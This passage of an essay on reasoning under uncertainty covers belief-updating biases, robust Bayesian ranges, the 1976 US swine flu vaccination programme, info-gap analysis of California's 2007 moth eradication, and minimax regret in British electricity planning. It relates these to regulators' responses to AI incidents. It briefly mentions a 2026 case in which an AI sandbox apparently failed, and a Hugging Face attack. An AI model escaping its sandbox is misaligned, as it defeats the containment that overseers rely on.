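| 64% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.0 |

People treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. When they could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A regulator with the same habit would commission a series of minor tests when one good comparison with older models would be more useful.

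The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win. They switched to underreacting in the third quarter and still underreacted in the fourth, when baskets are strong evidence.

In real markets, nobody knows the correct probability, so the researchers used a general property of Bayesian updating. If uncertainty is measured as p × (1 − p), a person who starts at 50% and ends up certain has removed 0.25 units of it. If that person updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.25 on average. For a market that twice goes from 50% to 70% and back before the answer arrives, the squared changes add up to 0.41, including the final move to 0% or 100%. One such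 case doesn't prove overreaction, but an average that high across many cases would mean that markets overreact.

The researchers applied this test to about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was only weak evidence about it. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by the right amount or too little. This evidence is less direct than the experiments because market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, but traders had real money at stake.

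The events of summer 2026 are only weak evidence of the same pattern. Officials reacted strongly to Amazon's demonstration, which turned out to be almost no evidence of a new ability, and OpenAI's staff reacted weakly to good evidence that a sandbox had failed. But these are only two cases, and political hostility and a flood of routine alerts could explain them just as well. The average errors are also fairly small. Someone who treats a ratio of 4 as 3.1 will raise a 5% chance to 14% instead of 17%.

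Augenblick and colleagues expect the pattern only when people pay attention to the evidence, know which way it points, can estimate its strength without systematic bias and realise that their estimate is rough. Several of these conditions can fail to hold in an AI incident. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, find that people who neglect several features of a situation at once can overreact to weak and strong signals alike. In an AI incident, those features might include how many attempts the model had and how often such reports prove true.

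Augenblick and colleagues also cite two studies of how people respond when evidence is withdrawn. In one, people underreacted to strong signals and underreacted even more when those signals were withdrawn. The other found overreaction to some retractions. If the first result holds for AI incidents, a later comparison with older models will not fully undo the alarm that the initial report caused.

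### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still object that its inputs are guesses when an event has no precedent. A gambler can count poker chips, but nobody has a reliable count of how many alarming AI reports reflected a capability jump. Zlotnick conceded much of this. The CIA collected a huge amount of information in the Cuban case, but it covered so few separate subjects that the starting odds still strongly influenced the result.

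He replied that an analyst can report just the factor by which the evidence shifts the odds, called the likelihood ratio, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds. He added that the analyst can repeat the calculation with several sets of figures to see whether the conclusion changes, which statisticians call robust Bayesian analysis. The table shows the results for three starting probabilities and three likelihood ratios, all invented.

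| Starting probability of a jump | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |

A range from 2% to 71% may be enough to choose a measure. As with a vaccination programme, the choice depends on whether the probability is above the threshold at which acting has a better expected outcome than not acting. A short pause might be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, in which case all nine results support it. None of them would support a permanent ban if that were worthwhile only above 80%.

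People will still disagree about measures in between. If a two-month suspension is worthwhile when the probability is above 20%, four of the nine results support it. People don't need to agree on a starting probability before looking for evidence that would settle the matter. For example, if tests show that older models can do the same thing, the ratio falls to about 1 whichever row they chose, and none of the results is above 20%.

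The reply works only if the range is wide enough and the list of hypotheses includes the truth. Schweitzer warned that a hypothesis given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence shows, and recommended a very small number instead. That does not help when nobody has listed the explanation, as happened with the Hugging Face attack. An analyst can set aside some probability for "something else", but will find it hard to estimate how likely any piece of evidence would be if that were true.

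## The 1976 swine flu decision: a national programme based on one outbreak

In March 1976, the US government decided to vaccinate the entire population against an influenza strain that had caused one outbreak, in an army camp. The officials responsible never worked out how likely an epidemic had to be for the programme to be worthwhile. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened from official files and interviews. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary who inherited the programme, had asked Neustadt and Fineberg for lessons.

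### The outbreak and the programme

Recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill in January 1976. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three other soldiers had caught swine flu, which normally infects pigs. Investigators eventually counted 13 sick men, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. David Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, and Donald Millar, who managed the programme there, put the number at more than 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Searches of the surrounding towns, other army camps and other countries found no further spread between people.

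The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. They were generalising from very few cases, mainly the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Many also expected a pandemic about once a decade, but a historical review that Neustadt and Fineberg cite counted ten definite pandemics in 250 years, 10 to 49 years apart.

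On March 10, the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Three days later, Sencer finished a memo proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on March 24 and asked Congress for $135 million.

Officials hoped to begin vaccinating in July. But trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Insurers also refused to cover the manufacturers, which would not bottle the vaccine until Congress, in August, protected them from some legal claims. Vaccination began on October 1, at first only for adults. By December 16, more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine. Sencer and Millar say 45 million. *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, reports that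 43.2 million people, about 21% of the population, had any flu vaccine that season.

The first alarm about the vaccine was false. On October 11, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. All three had heart conditions, and investigators found no link to the vaccine. Millar then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told the states this in advance, since its own staff had expected such deaths.

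The second alarm was real. In November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. As more reports arrived, the CDC compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and on December 16 the government suspended the programme. By January, the syndrome seemed to be about 11 times as common among vaccinated people, with a roughly 1 in 105,000 risk of developing it and a 1 in 2 million risk of dying from it. OTA puts the number of cases among recipients at about 500. Mass vaccination never resumed, and there was no epidemic. That autumn, investigators found only one case of swine flu that they could not link directly to pigs.

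### How a small chance came to look certain

Most members of the advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, though the flu specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one was very likely. None of them mentioned a number at the meeting, and within two weeks the risk was being described quite differently.

| Date in March | Who | How they described the chance of a pandemic |
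|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most committee members | 2% to 20%, which they kept to themselves |
| 13 | Sencer, in his memo | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 22 | Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, to Ford | Unknown, though he once offered "one to 99" |
| 24 | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" |

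Mathews had asked for the probability and was told it was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero and considered that enough to act on, although the probability is above zero for almost any new virus.

These descriptions also combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. Suppose a committee member thought the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of being that deadly. The chance of another 1918 would then be 1 in 2,500. A colleague who put both chances at 20% would get 1 in 25, a hundred times higher. They could have voted for the same programme without discovering how much their estimates differed.

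The committee members told Neustadt and Fineberg what their private estimates had been more than a year later, when they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered the estimates as lower than they were. The estimates that some members gave in the weeks after the decision are better evidence.

### The probability at which vaccination pays

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected those estimates by the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their judgements anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their economic analysis used a 10% probability of an epidemic. An epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive measures, while buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 per person in the target group.

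With these figures, a programme for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. Acceptance matters because the analysis counts the cost for everyone in the target group, but only people who take the vaccine are protected. Offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best choice, but there was no need to restrict it to people at high medical risk.

The 59% figure can be turned into a break-even probability, the chance of an epidemic at which the expected savings just equal the cost. If the savings rise in proportion to both the chance of an epidemic and the share of people vaccinated, a programme breaks even when

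probability × acceptance × saving per vaccinated person in an epidemic = cost per person in the target group.

With a break-even probability of 0.10, an acceptance rate of 0.59 and a cost of $1, the saving must be about $17. That is plausible, because six billion dollars is about $28 per American, and OTA later estimated that flu vaccines of the 1970s were about 60% effective, which gives a saving of about $17. With the cost and saving fixed at these values, the break-even probability depends only on acceptance.

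| Acceptance | Where the figure comes from | Break-even probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Cooper's target, as he described it to Congress | 6% |
| 59% | The threshold that Schoenbaum and colleagues calculated | 10% |
| 53% | Americans who told a Gallup poll in August that they intended to have the injection | 11% |
| 26% | Adults aged 20 to 64 who had a flu vaccine that season | 23% |

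Someone who thought an epidemic had a 2% chance should have rejected the programme even if everybody accepted the vaccine, while someone who thought the chance was 20% should have supported it if more than about 30% of people accepted. The committee members' private estimates therefore supported both decisions, and it is important for people to share their estimates when they differ in this way. Schoenbaum and colleagues published their analysis on September 30, the day before vaccination began.

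### Two decisions under one deadline

Sencer presented the choice as "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. The decision to manufacture the vaccine did have to be made that quickly. Drug companies grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not resume production for several months. But nobody could receive the vaccine before summer, so the decision to vaccinate could have waited. Neustadt and Fineberg regard combining the two decisions as a central mistake.

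Separating the purchase of the vaccine from its use would also have made the

second decision easier to justify. Half of the $1 per person was for buying the vaccine. Once the government had spent that money, it would have had only the cost of giving the vaccine left to weigh, and the break-even probability would have halved, to between 5% and 6% at 53% acceptance. By then, officials would also have had several more months of evidence about whether the virus was spreading. Anthropic separated preparation from use in a similar way with its ASL-3 safeguards.

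Officials had reasons for deciding only once. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no point in asking a busy president to decide twice. Sencer had been fighting the budget office for years and may have doubted that it would approve a second step. A senior health official warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Officials could have addressed much of this concern by agreeing on a trigger in March. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a second outbreak of a stated size, which would have started vaccination without another political fight.

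The committee's reasoning also made waiting hard to justify. Reuel Stallones, a public health dean who served on it, later described four possible outcomes, depending on whether there was a programme and whether there was a pandemic. In his account, public health suffered only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This treats a programme without a pandemic as harmless, although most of the committee thought that outcome was the most likely.

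### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, another committee member, thought doctors should be cautious about injecting anything into 200 million people. At the March 10 meeting, he asked at what point in the preparations and in the course of the disease the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Sencer, who was chairing, did not pursue the question. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered it as a serious question that nobody answered.

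Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking the supporters of any plan what evidence, arriving when, would make them change course, and what they would do instead. They would prefer experts to state probabilities, but offer this question as a substitute because many doctors disliked attaching numbers to their judgements. The answers still give some information about probability, since a person who says that a quiet summer would change their mind is implying that a quiet summer would be less likely if a pandemic were coming than if one were not.

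In an April letter to Sencer, Alexander proposed making the vaccine but holding it back unless there was another outbreak, and he mentioned September as a time to reassess. He accepted that a delay might allow some deaths in a first wave, but vaccination could still weaken later waves, and the most severe wave of 1918 had not been the first.

In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and supported Ford's announcement, also argued for stockpiling. He wanted trained volunteers who could vaccinate an entire area within a day or two. The CDC replied that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, that immunity took another two weeks to develop, and that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months. If so, stockpiled vaccine would reach many people too late.

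The objection was serious, but the CDC's staff had built pessimistic assumptions into their study, such as clinics that closed on Sundays even in an emergency. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that within six weeks his state could have reached everyone it was ever going to reach. Even at that speed, the first places affected would have had little protection. Whether waiting was acceptable depended on how many lives it would risk if a pandemic came, and on how much less likely a pandemic would look by autumn.

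The southern hemisphere's winter was a useful test, and no swine flu appeared there. Suppose, with an invented figure, that if a pandemic was coming, there was a 30% chance of seeing no further outbreak by September. Bayes' rule would then reduce the 10% estimate to about 3%. Some experts would have found the lack of outbreaks less reassuring, because they feared that the virus was spreading unnoticed and would emerge in the winter. If they put the chance of seeing no further outbreak at 70%, the estimate would fall only to about 7%. The break-even point for giving vaccine that the government had already bought lies between these two estimates.

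### Was the programme an overreaction?

Sencer and Millar still defended the programme 30 years later. In earlier pandemics, manufacturers had not had time to produce much vaccine, but in 1976 they did. Flu vaccines had a long record of safe use, and military versions had included a related strain for years without any documented harm. When lives are at stake, they write, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction".

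A rough calculation supports part of this defence. Even a 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths. A vaccine that was 60% effective and reached everyone might prevent 240 of them. At the rate officials estimated in January 1977, vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. So vaccinating everyone could be better than doing nothing, even if a deadly pandemic was very unlikely. But officials could also have stockpiled the vaccine, which might have saved many of the same lives in a pandemic and would have spared healthy people the risk if none came.

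Other countries responded less strongly to the same outbreak. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, while Canada aimed to cover about half its population. The World Health Organization recommended waiting to see what happened. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that limits on how much vaccine its member states could produce drove that recommendation, so it supports Alexander less than it seems to.

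Ordering the vaccine in March was a proportionate response. The egg deadline was close, the possible harm was enormous, and the programme's whole budget was small beside the cost of an epidemic. Promising in the same month to give the vaccine to everyone went further than the evidence justified, because officials would have lost nothing by waiting to decide. Starting mass vaccination in October was also an overreaction, though less clearly than the programme's reputation suggests. On cost alone, the decision was close. But nobody had found a second outbreak in eight months, there was no plan to protect most children, who usually spread flu, and the head of the CDC's monitoring team expected some neurological side effects without knowing how common they would be.

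This judgement does not depend on knowing that the pandemic never arrived. Alexander had put his main objection in writing in April, and by June he was saying on national television that an epidemic looked unlikely. Sencer and Millar themselves concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. Ford had given the public no conditions under which he would reconsider, and he had no clear reason to reconsider as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible.

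The suspension in December was reasonable, since even a rare side effect outweighed protection against a disease that nobody was catching. But it also held back the vaccine against Victoria flu, the ordinary strain of the time, because manufacturers had mixed their supply of it with swine flu vaccine. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January 1977, the doses that could protect elderly people against it were still on hold. Califano released them for high-risk groups on February 8.

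## Info-gap analysis and the 2007 moth detection in California

When the light brown apple moth was found in California in 2007, some specialists expected billions of dollars of damage a year and others expected none. They had no agreed probabilities, whereas the experts who advised on swine flu had rough ones, though they kept them private. Info-gap analysis, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel, is meant for disputes like the one over the moth. An analyst asks how wrong the best estimate can be before an option fails, rather than how likely a bad outcome is.

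### How the method works

The method combines a description of the uncertainty, a model that turns decisions into outcomes, and a requirement that the outcome must meet, as Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, explains. For a pest that might damage crops, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Make a best estimate of the loss, such as $1.1 billion.
2. Put a range around the estimate that widens as a number h, the horizon of uncertainty, increases. If the unit of error is $0.2 billion, the range runs from $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion when h is 1, and from $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion when h is 2. There is no largest h.
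3. State a requirement, such as a loss of no more than $1.5 billion.
4. Find the largest h at which every value in the range still meets the requirement. This number is the option's robustness, and here it is 2.

In symbols, the robustness of an option f is

ĥ(f, Lc) = max { h : L(f, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(h) }

where u is the uncertain loss, U(h) is the range of losses at horizon h, L is the total loss including the cost of the option, and Lc is the largest acceptable total. When the range widens evenly, as in the example, this becomes

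robustness = (largest acceptable loss − estimated total loss) ÷ unit of error

or zero if the result is negative.

A stricter requirement always leaves less room for error. If the limit equals the estimate, robustness is zero, because even the smallest unfavourable error breaks the limit. Ben-Haim therefore advises against ranking options by their estimated outcomes. A companion measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make an unusually good outcome possible.

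### The emergency programme

According to *Failure by design* (Carey, Harder and colleagues, 2022), a retired entomologist found the moth, which is native to Australia, in his Berkeley garden in early 2007. The federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) confirmed the find in March. Its *Response to Petitions for the Reclassification of Light Brown Apple Moth* (2014) dates the confirmation to March 16, but APHIS (2021) dates it to March 22. California quarantined 182 square miles in April, and the federal government issued a quarantine order on May 2.

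In June, a working group of ten scientists recommended eradicating the moth. Nobody had ever eradicated it anywhere, but the group thought it possible because the Californian population was still small, according to the California Court of Appeal's *North Coast Rivers Alliance v. Kawamura*. If the group was right, eradication would become impossible as the moth spread, which was a good reason to hurry. In September, the state legislature declared the moth a "clear, present, significant, and imminent danger" and funded an emergency programme.

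The main tool was a synthetic version of female moths' scent, which confuses males looking for a mate. Officials planned to spray it from aircraft monthly for nine months of each year, for five to seven years, over regions where 8 to 10 million people lived. They made 15 night-time spraying flights over Santa Cruz and Monterey counties in late 2007 under an emergency exemption, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *State Vows to Ensure Moth Spraying Is Safe*.

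More than 600 people then complained of health effects. The complaints were weak evidence that the spray had made people ill, since the spraying was well publicised and some of those people would have fallen ill anyway. But officials had little evidence to reassure people with. Two state agencies had noted that this would be one of the first times aircraft had sprayed the product over a heavily populated area.

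Thirty-two city and county governments passed resolutions against the programme, and opponents filed five lawsuits. In spring 2008, a state court suspended the spraying. On June 19, California gave up aerial spraying over urban areas, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Light Brown Apple Moth in California*. Officials said the plan changed because breeding sterile moths for release had progressed faster than expected, as PCT's *California decides on new plan to stop moth* reports.

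### The dispute over how harmful the moth was

In May 2008, James Carey and two other University of California entomologists told the US agriculture secretary that eradication was impossible and unnecessary. They argued that growers could control the moth with the methods they already used against similar insects, and that a moth found across hundreds of miles had probably lived in California for decades without anyone noticing any damage. If so, the discovery meant that somebody had finally looked for the moth rather than that a new threat had arrived, as when someone first tests for an AI ability that older models already had.

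APHIS replied that a 2005 survey of the infested areas had found no moths. The number caught in traps also rose from 10,285 in 2007 to 62,346 in 2008, which looked like a fast-growing invasion. But officials had set more traps over a wider area, so they would have caught more moths even if the population had not grown.

After opponents petitioned the government to reclassify the moth, the Department of Agriculture asked the National Research Council to review its draft reply. The National Academies Press published the review in September 2009. The committee found that APHIS had the legal authority to treat the moth as a pest requiring action, because the law required only that a pest have potential economic importance and did not specify how much. The news release, *Light brown apple moth classification for eradication and quarantine was justified* (2009), led with that finding.

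The committee was much more critical of the science. The agency's map of where the moth could live left out the effects of extreme heat, and in its economic analysis the agency counted a whole county as at risk if a single 10-by-10-kilometre square was suitable. The $9 billion estimate of potential trade losses seemed to come from an extreme and presumably unlikely case. The committee also concluded that nobody could rigorously establish when the moth had arrived, since earlier trapping was probably inadequate. It asked APHIS to separate worst cases from likely ones and to study whether eradication was feasible and worth the cost, which the draft reply had not discussed.

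In March 2010, APHIS announced that the moth had spread too far to eradicate with available tools and switched to controlling it. Four years later, the agency still defended the quarantine by comparing at least $694 million in avoided annual sales losses with almost $100 million in federal emergency funding, a ratio of 6.9 to 1. That ratio assumes the programme would prevent the entire loss. In December 2021, APHIS ended the quarantine because the moth had done no significant damage to commercial agriculture. Carey and colleagues put the cost of the 14-year programme at $100 million to $200 million.

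On the evidence available in 2007, trapping and a quarantine were reasonable. Officials could reverse both, and the federal programme persuaded Canada, Mexico and other states to keep accepting crops from uninfested Californian counties. Spraying cities was an overreaction, because officials had no example of a successful eradication and little evidence about the effects on residents. They also had serious doubts about how much harm the moth would do, which they could have investigated first. Carey and colleagues add that the programme had no milestones for reassessment or criteria for ending it. They are not neutral, since several of them had opposed the programme for years and the restrictions had directly affected one of them, Harder. But the same omission made the swine flu programme hard to stop.

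### How the preferred option reverses

*Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) used the moth to illustrate info-gap analysis. Osteen worked for the Department of Agriculture, but the analysis did not guide the eradication decision because it appeared three years after officials had abandoned eradication.

Ben-Haim and colleagues divide the experts into three camps. Optimists think the moth is harmless. Activists think it is harmful but a programme can at least contain it. Pessimists agree it is harmful but think no programme will help. In the main analysis, Ben-Haim and colleagues leave out the optimists as a precaution and compare two options, using figures they describe as typical of the case at various stages.

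| Option | Cost of programme | Estimated annual loss | Estimated total | Unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Intervene | $0.09 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.55 billion |

Intervention has the lower estimated total, but also a much larger unit of error. It might fail to stop the moth, and it might also injure people's health or provoke trade sanctions, making the total worse than if officials had done nothing. The formula gives these results for five possible limits on the total loss:

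| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of doing nothing | Robustness of intervening | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | 0 | 0.7 | Intervene |
| $1.2 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 | Intervene |
| $1.36 billion | 1.3 | 1.3 | Equal |
| $1.5 billion | 2.0 | 1.6 | Do nothing |
| $2.0 billion | 4.5 | 2.5 | Do nothing |

An official should therefore intervene if they cannot accept a loss above about $1.4 billion, and otherwise do nothing. Ben-Haim calls this switch preference reversal. It occurs because each extra $0.2 billion of acceptable loss covers one more unit of error if the official does nothing, but only about a third of a unit if they intervene.

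Despite the reversal, intervention is not safe under a strict limit. Wherever it is the better option, its robustness is below 1.3, so an error of one and a third units would push the loss over the limit. Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that an official who thinks errors of "a few" units are plausible should conclude that neither option can reliably keep the loss that low. Doing nothing is more robust at the higher loss limits that an official could reliably stay within.

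They also extend the analysis to two periods, with losses in the second counting for 30% less. The order of preference again reverses completely, this time at a total of $2.3 billion. But the calculation leaves out learning, so the second period repeats the first. An official could have spent the first year checking farms for damage and then decided whether to intervene, and the analysis doesn't count the benefit of doing so. This is a serious omission for an AI incident, where a few days of testing may change what the evidence means.

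### When the estimate is badly wrong

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap analysis since 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls it a "voodoo decision theory". He objects that its users admit their estimate may be little better than a guess, but still measure a decision's robustness by how far the truth could be from that estimate before the decision could fail. He compares this to a treasure hunter who searches around Melbourne because of a rumour, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich 2012) makes the same case against using such a local measure for severe uncertainty.

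One part of this objection does not affect the moth analysis. Sniedovich shows that an option can fail near the estimate but do well across most of the remaining possibilities, and that its robustness score will not reflect this. In the moth analysis, a larger loss is always worse, so if an option breaks the limit at one level of loss, it also breaks it at every higher level. Searching outwards from the estimate therefore finds the only point at which the option starts to fail.

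Starting from the wrong estimate is a much bigger problem. The choice of expert matters more than any amount of robustness around that expert's estimate. With a limit of $1.0 billion, doing nothing has a robustness of zero, although credible entomologists were saying in 2008 that it would cost nothing. If the analyst starts from the optimists' own figures, which are an estimated loss of zero for either option and a unit of error of $0.2 billion, doing nothing is more robust at every limit above zero, because intervention only adds the $0.09 billion cost of the programme.

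In his theory, Ben-Haim does warn against trusting estimates, and he and his colleagues offer a partial remedy. They let the official weight each camp by how credible it seems and use the weighted average of the losses. With weights of 20% for the optimists and 40% for each of the other two camps, the preferred option still reverses as the limit changes. With 70% for the optimists and 15% for each of the others, doing nothing is more robust at every limit.

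The difference arises because intervention costs $0.09 billion in any case but saves $0.55 billion only if the activists are right. It therefore has the lower estimated total only if the weight given to the activists' view is above 0.09 ÷ 0.55, or about 16%. This is a break-even probability, like the one for the swine flu vaccine. The remedy works, but it requires the probabilities that info-gap analysis was supposed to avoid.

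The unit of error matters just as much. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), on Sniedovich's website, quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who warned that the way analysts measure error is likely to affect the result and that they often don't discuss this choice. Both points apply to the moth analysis. Ben-Haim and colleagues allow analysts to use the estimated loss as the unit of error if no better measure is available, which would make the unit $1.1 billion for doing nothing and $0.55 billion for intervening. Intervention would then be more robust at every limit above $0.64 billion, and the reversal would disappear. Ben-Haim and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at $0.2 billion and $0.55 billion, so their main result depends on two numbers that readers cannot check.

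Ben-Haim also argues that robustness can stand in for probability, because the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement. *Info-Gap Economics* proves this for certain models in which the requirement limits the outcome in only one direction. For the moth, it would hold if errors, measured in each option's own units, followed the same distribution for both options. Robustness would then work like a count of standard deviations, and the more robust option would always have a better chance of staying under the limit. But it is hard to see why errors in forecasting how much the moth will eat should follow the same distribution as errors in forecasting the effects of an untried spraying campaign.

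The method can still be useful despite these weaknesses, but its users have to justify their starting point. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes Hayes and colleagues, who ask future users to explain why the method should give insight in their situation, instead of simply claiming that it handles severe uncertainty.

### Whether it is a worst-case rule

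Sniedovich's other main objection is that info-gap analysis is not new. He argues that it is a special case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

His proof treats the horizon h as part of the choice. Each combination of an option and a horizon scores h if every value in the range meets the requirement, and zero if any value fails. The combination with the highest worst-case score includes the option that info-gap analysis ranks as most robust.

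Ben-Haim had rejected this description in 1999, years before Sniedovich's proof, writing that his method is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis". He argued that its ranges can grow without limit, so for any bad event there is a worse one at a larger horizon. This does not refute the proof, because Sniedovich needs only the worst case within each range, which the robustness formula already requires the analyst to check.

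Ben-Haim and colleagues argue more convincingly that the two methods require different judgements from the user. Applying maximin in the usual way requires deciding how large the errors could be, while info-gap analysis requires deciding how large a loss is acceptable. Suppose an official is sure that errors will not exceed one unit. The worst total is then $1.30 billion for doing nothing and $1.19 billion for intervening, so maximin favours intervention. If errors could reach two units, the worst totals are $1.50 billion and $1.74 billion, and maximin favours doing nothing. The maximin choice switches at about 1.3 units, where both worst totals are $1.36 billion. The info-gap preference reverses at the same point.

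So Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right that the methods differ in use. Info-gap analysis is more convenient for an official who has a firm limit on losses but no idea how large the errors could be. This advantage shrinks once the official has to decide whether a robustness of 1.3 is enough, because that requires judging how large the errors could plausibly be.

The limit also has to be firm. Ben-Haim and colleagues describe a policymaker who begins by rejecting any loss above $0.2 billion, learns that no option comes close to that, and settles for a higher limit. Raising the limit can be sensible, but it also lets someone choose a limit to suit a decision they have already made. With the moth figures, a limit of $1.2 billion justifies intervention and a limit of $1.5 billion justifies doing nothing. An agency or AI company can guard against this by publishing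 its limit before anyone calculates the robustness of its options, and by explaining any later change.

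## Minimax regret in British electricity planning

An official who uses info-gap analysis has to name the largest loss they could accept. Minimax regret needs only a list of options, a list of possible futures and the cost of each option in each future, with no loss limit or probabilities. Electricity planners in Great Britain call it least worst regret and have used it since about 2014 to decide how much generating capacity to buy and which power lines to build. The sums are large. In June 2026, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the grid, set out 43 projects for the 2030s that would cost around £90 billion, as Stone reports in *NESO*.

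### The rule

The regret of option i in future j is

r(i, j) = c(i, j) − min over all options k of c(k, j)

where c(i, j) is the cost of option i in future j, and the last term is the cost of the cheapest option in that same future. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. With two options and two futures, and invented costs, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Cost in future 1 | Cost in future 2 | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Largest regret |
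|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The planner chooses B. A planner who wanted only to keep the largest possible cost as low as possible would choose A, because A never costs more than 10.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains why regret is usually a better measure than cost. Suppose everything is expensive in one future whatever the planner does, perhaps because the country is also building a hydrogen network to heat its homes. A planner who looks only at the largest cost will choose the cheapest option in that future, even if it is only slightly cheaper there and much worse in all the others. Subtracting the cost of the best option in each future removes the expense the planner cannot affect. In the paper's test with random costs, three options and two equally likely futures, minimising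 the largest regret led to an average cost about 4% lower than minimising the largest cost.

### Why planners adopted it

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely British homes are to switch to hydrogen instead of electric heat pumps. The answer depends partly on government policy, so a public planner that published probabilities would be guessing what ministers will do. The planner's decisions are also worth a lot of money to particular companies. Anderson and Zachary note that a fixed procedure helps a planner avoid any suspicion of favouritism, and minimax regret is one that doesn't require probabilities.

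NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) gives an illustrative example with two network upgrades. The planner can have each built by its earliest possible date or delay it, so there are four possible decisions.

| Decision | Cost in scenario 1 | Cost in scenario 2 | Cost in scenario 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first upgrade early | £149m | £100m | £145m | £102m |
| Only the second upgrade early | £98m | £65m | £140m | £51m |
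| Both early | £200m | £98m | £135m | £153m |
| Delay both | £47m | £68m | £150m | £15m |

Delaying both upgrades is the least worst regret choice. It is the cheapest decision only in the first scenario, but it never costs over £15 million more than the cheapest. This reasoning is easy to explain to the public and to the companies that build the lines.

When a single scenario is enough to justify a project, NESO's analysts investigate why, and they may give the project a lower priority if the need for it is doubtful.

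### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Adding a third option, C, to the first example shows the rule's main flaw. C costs nothing in future 1 and 30 in future 2. The costs of A and B stay the same.

| Option | Cost in future 1 | Cost in future 2 | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

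The planner now chooses A instead of B. C has the largest regret of the three, so nobody would choose it, but it is the cheapest option in future 1, so it raises the regret of A and B in that future. B's largest regret rises from 7 to 12, while A's stays at 10. Decision theorists say the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third that nobody picks.

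The same thing could happen after an AI incident. Suppose future 1 is a false alarm and future 2 is a capability jump. Option A then resembles a partial restriction, B resembles a ban, and C resembles doing nothing. A regulator using these numbers would impose a ban if it left doing nothing off its list of options, but only a partial restriction if it included doing nothing.

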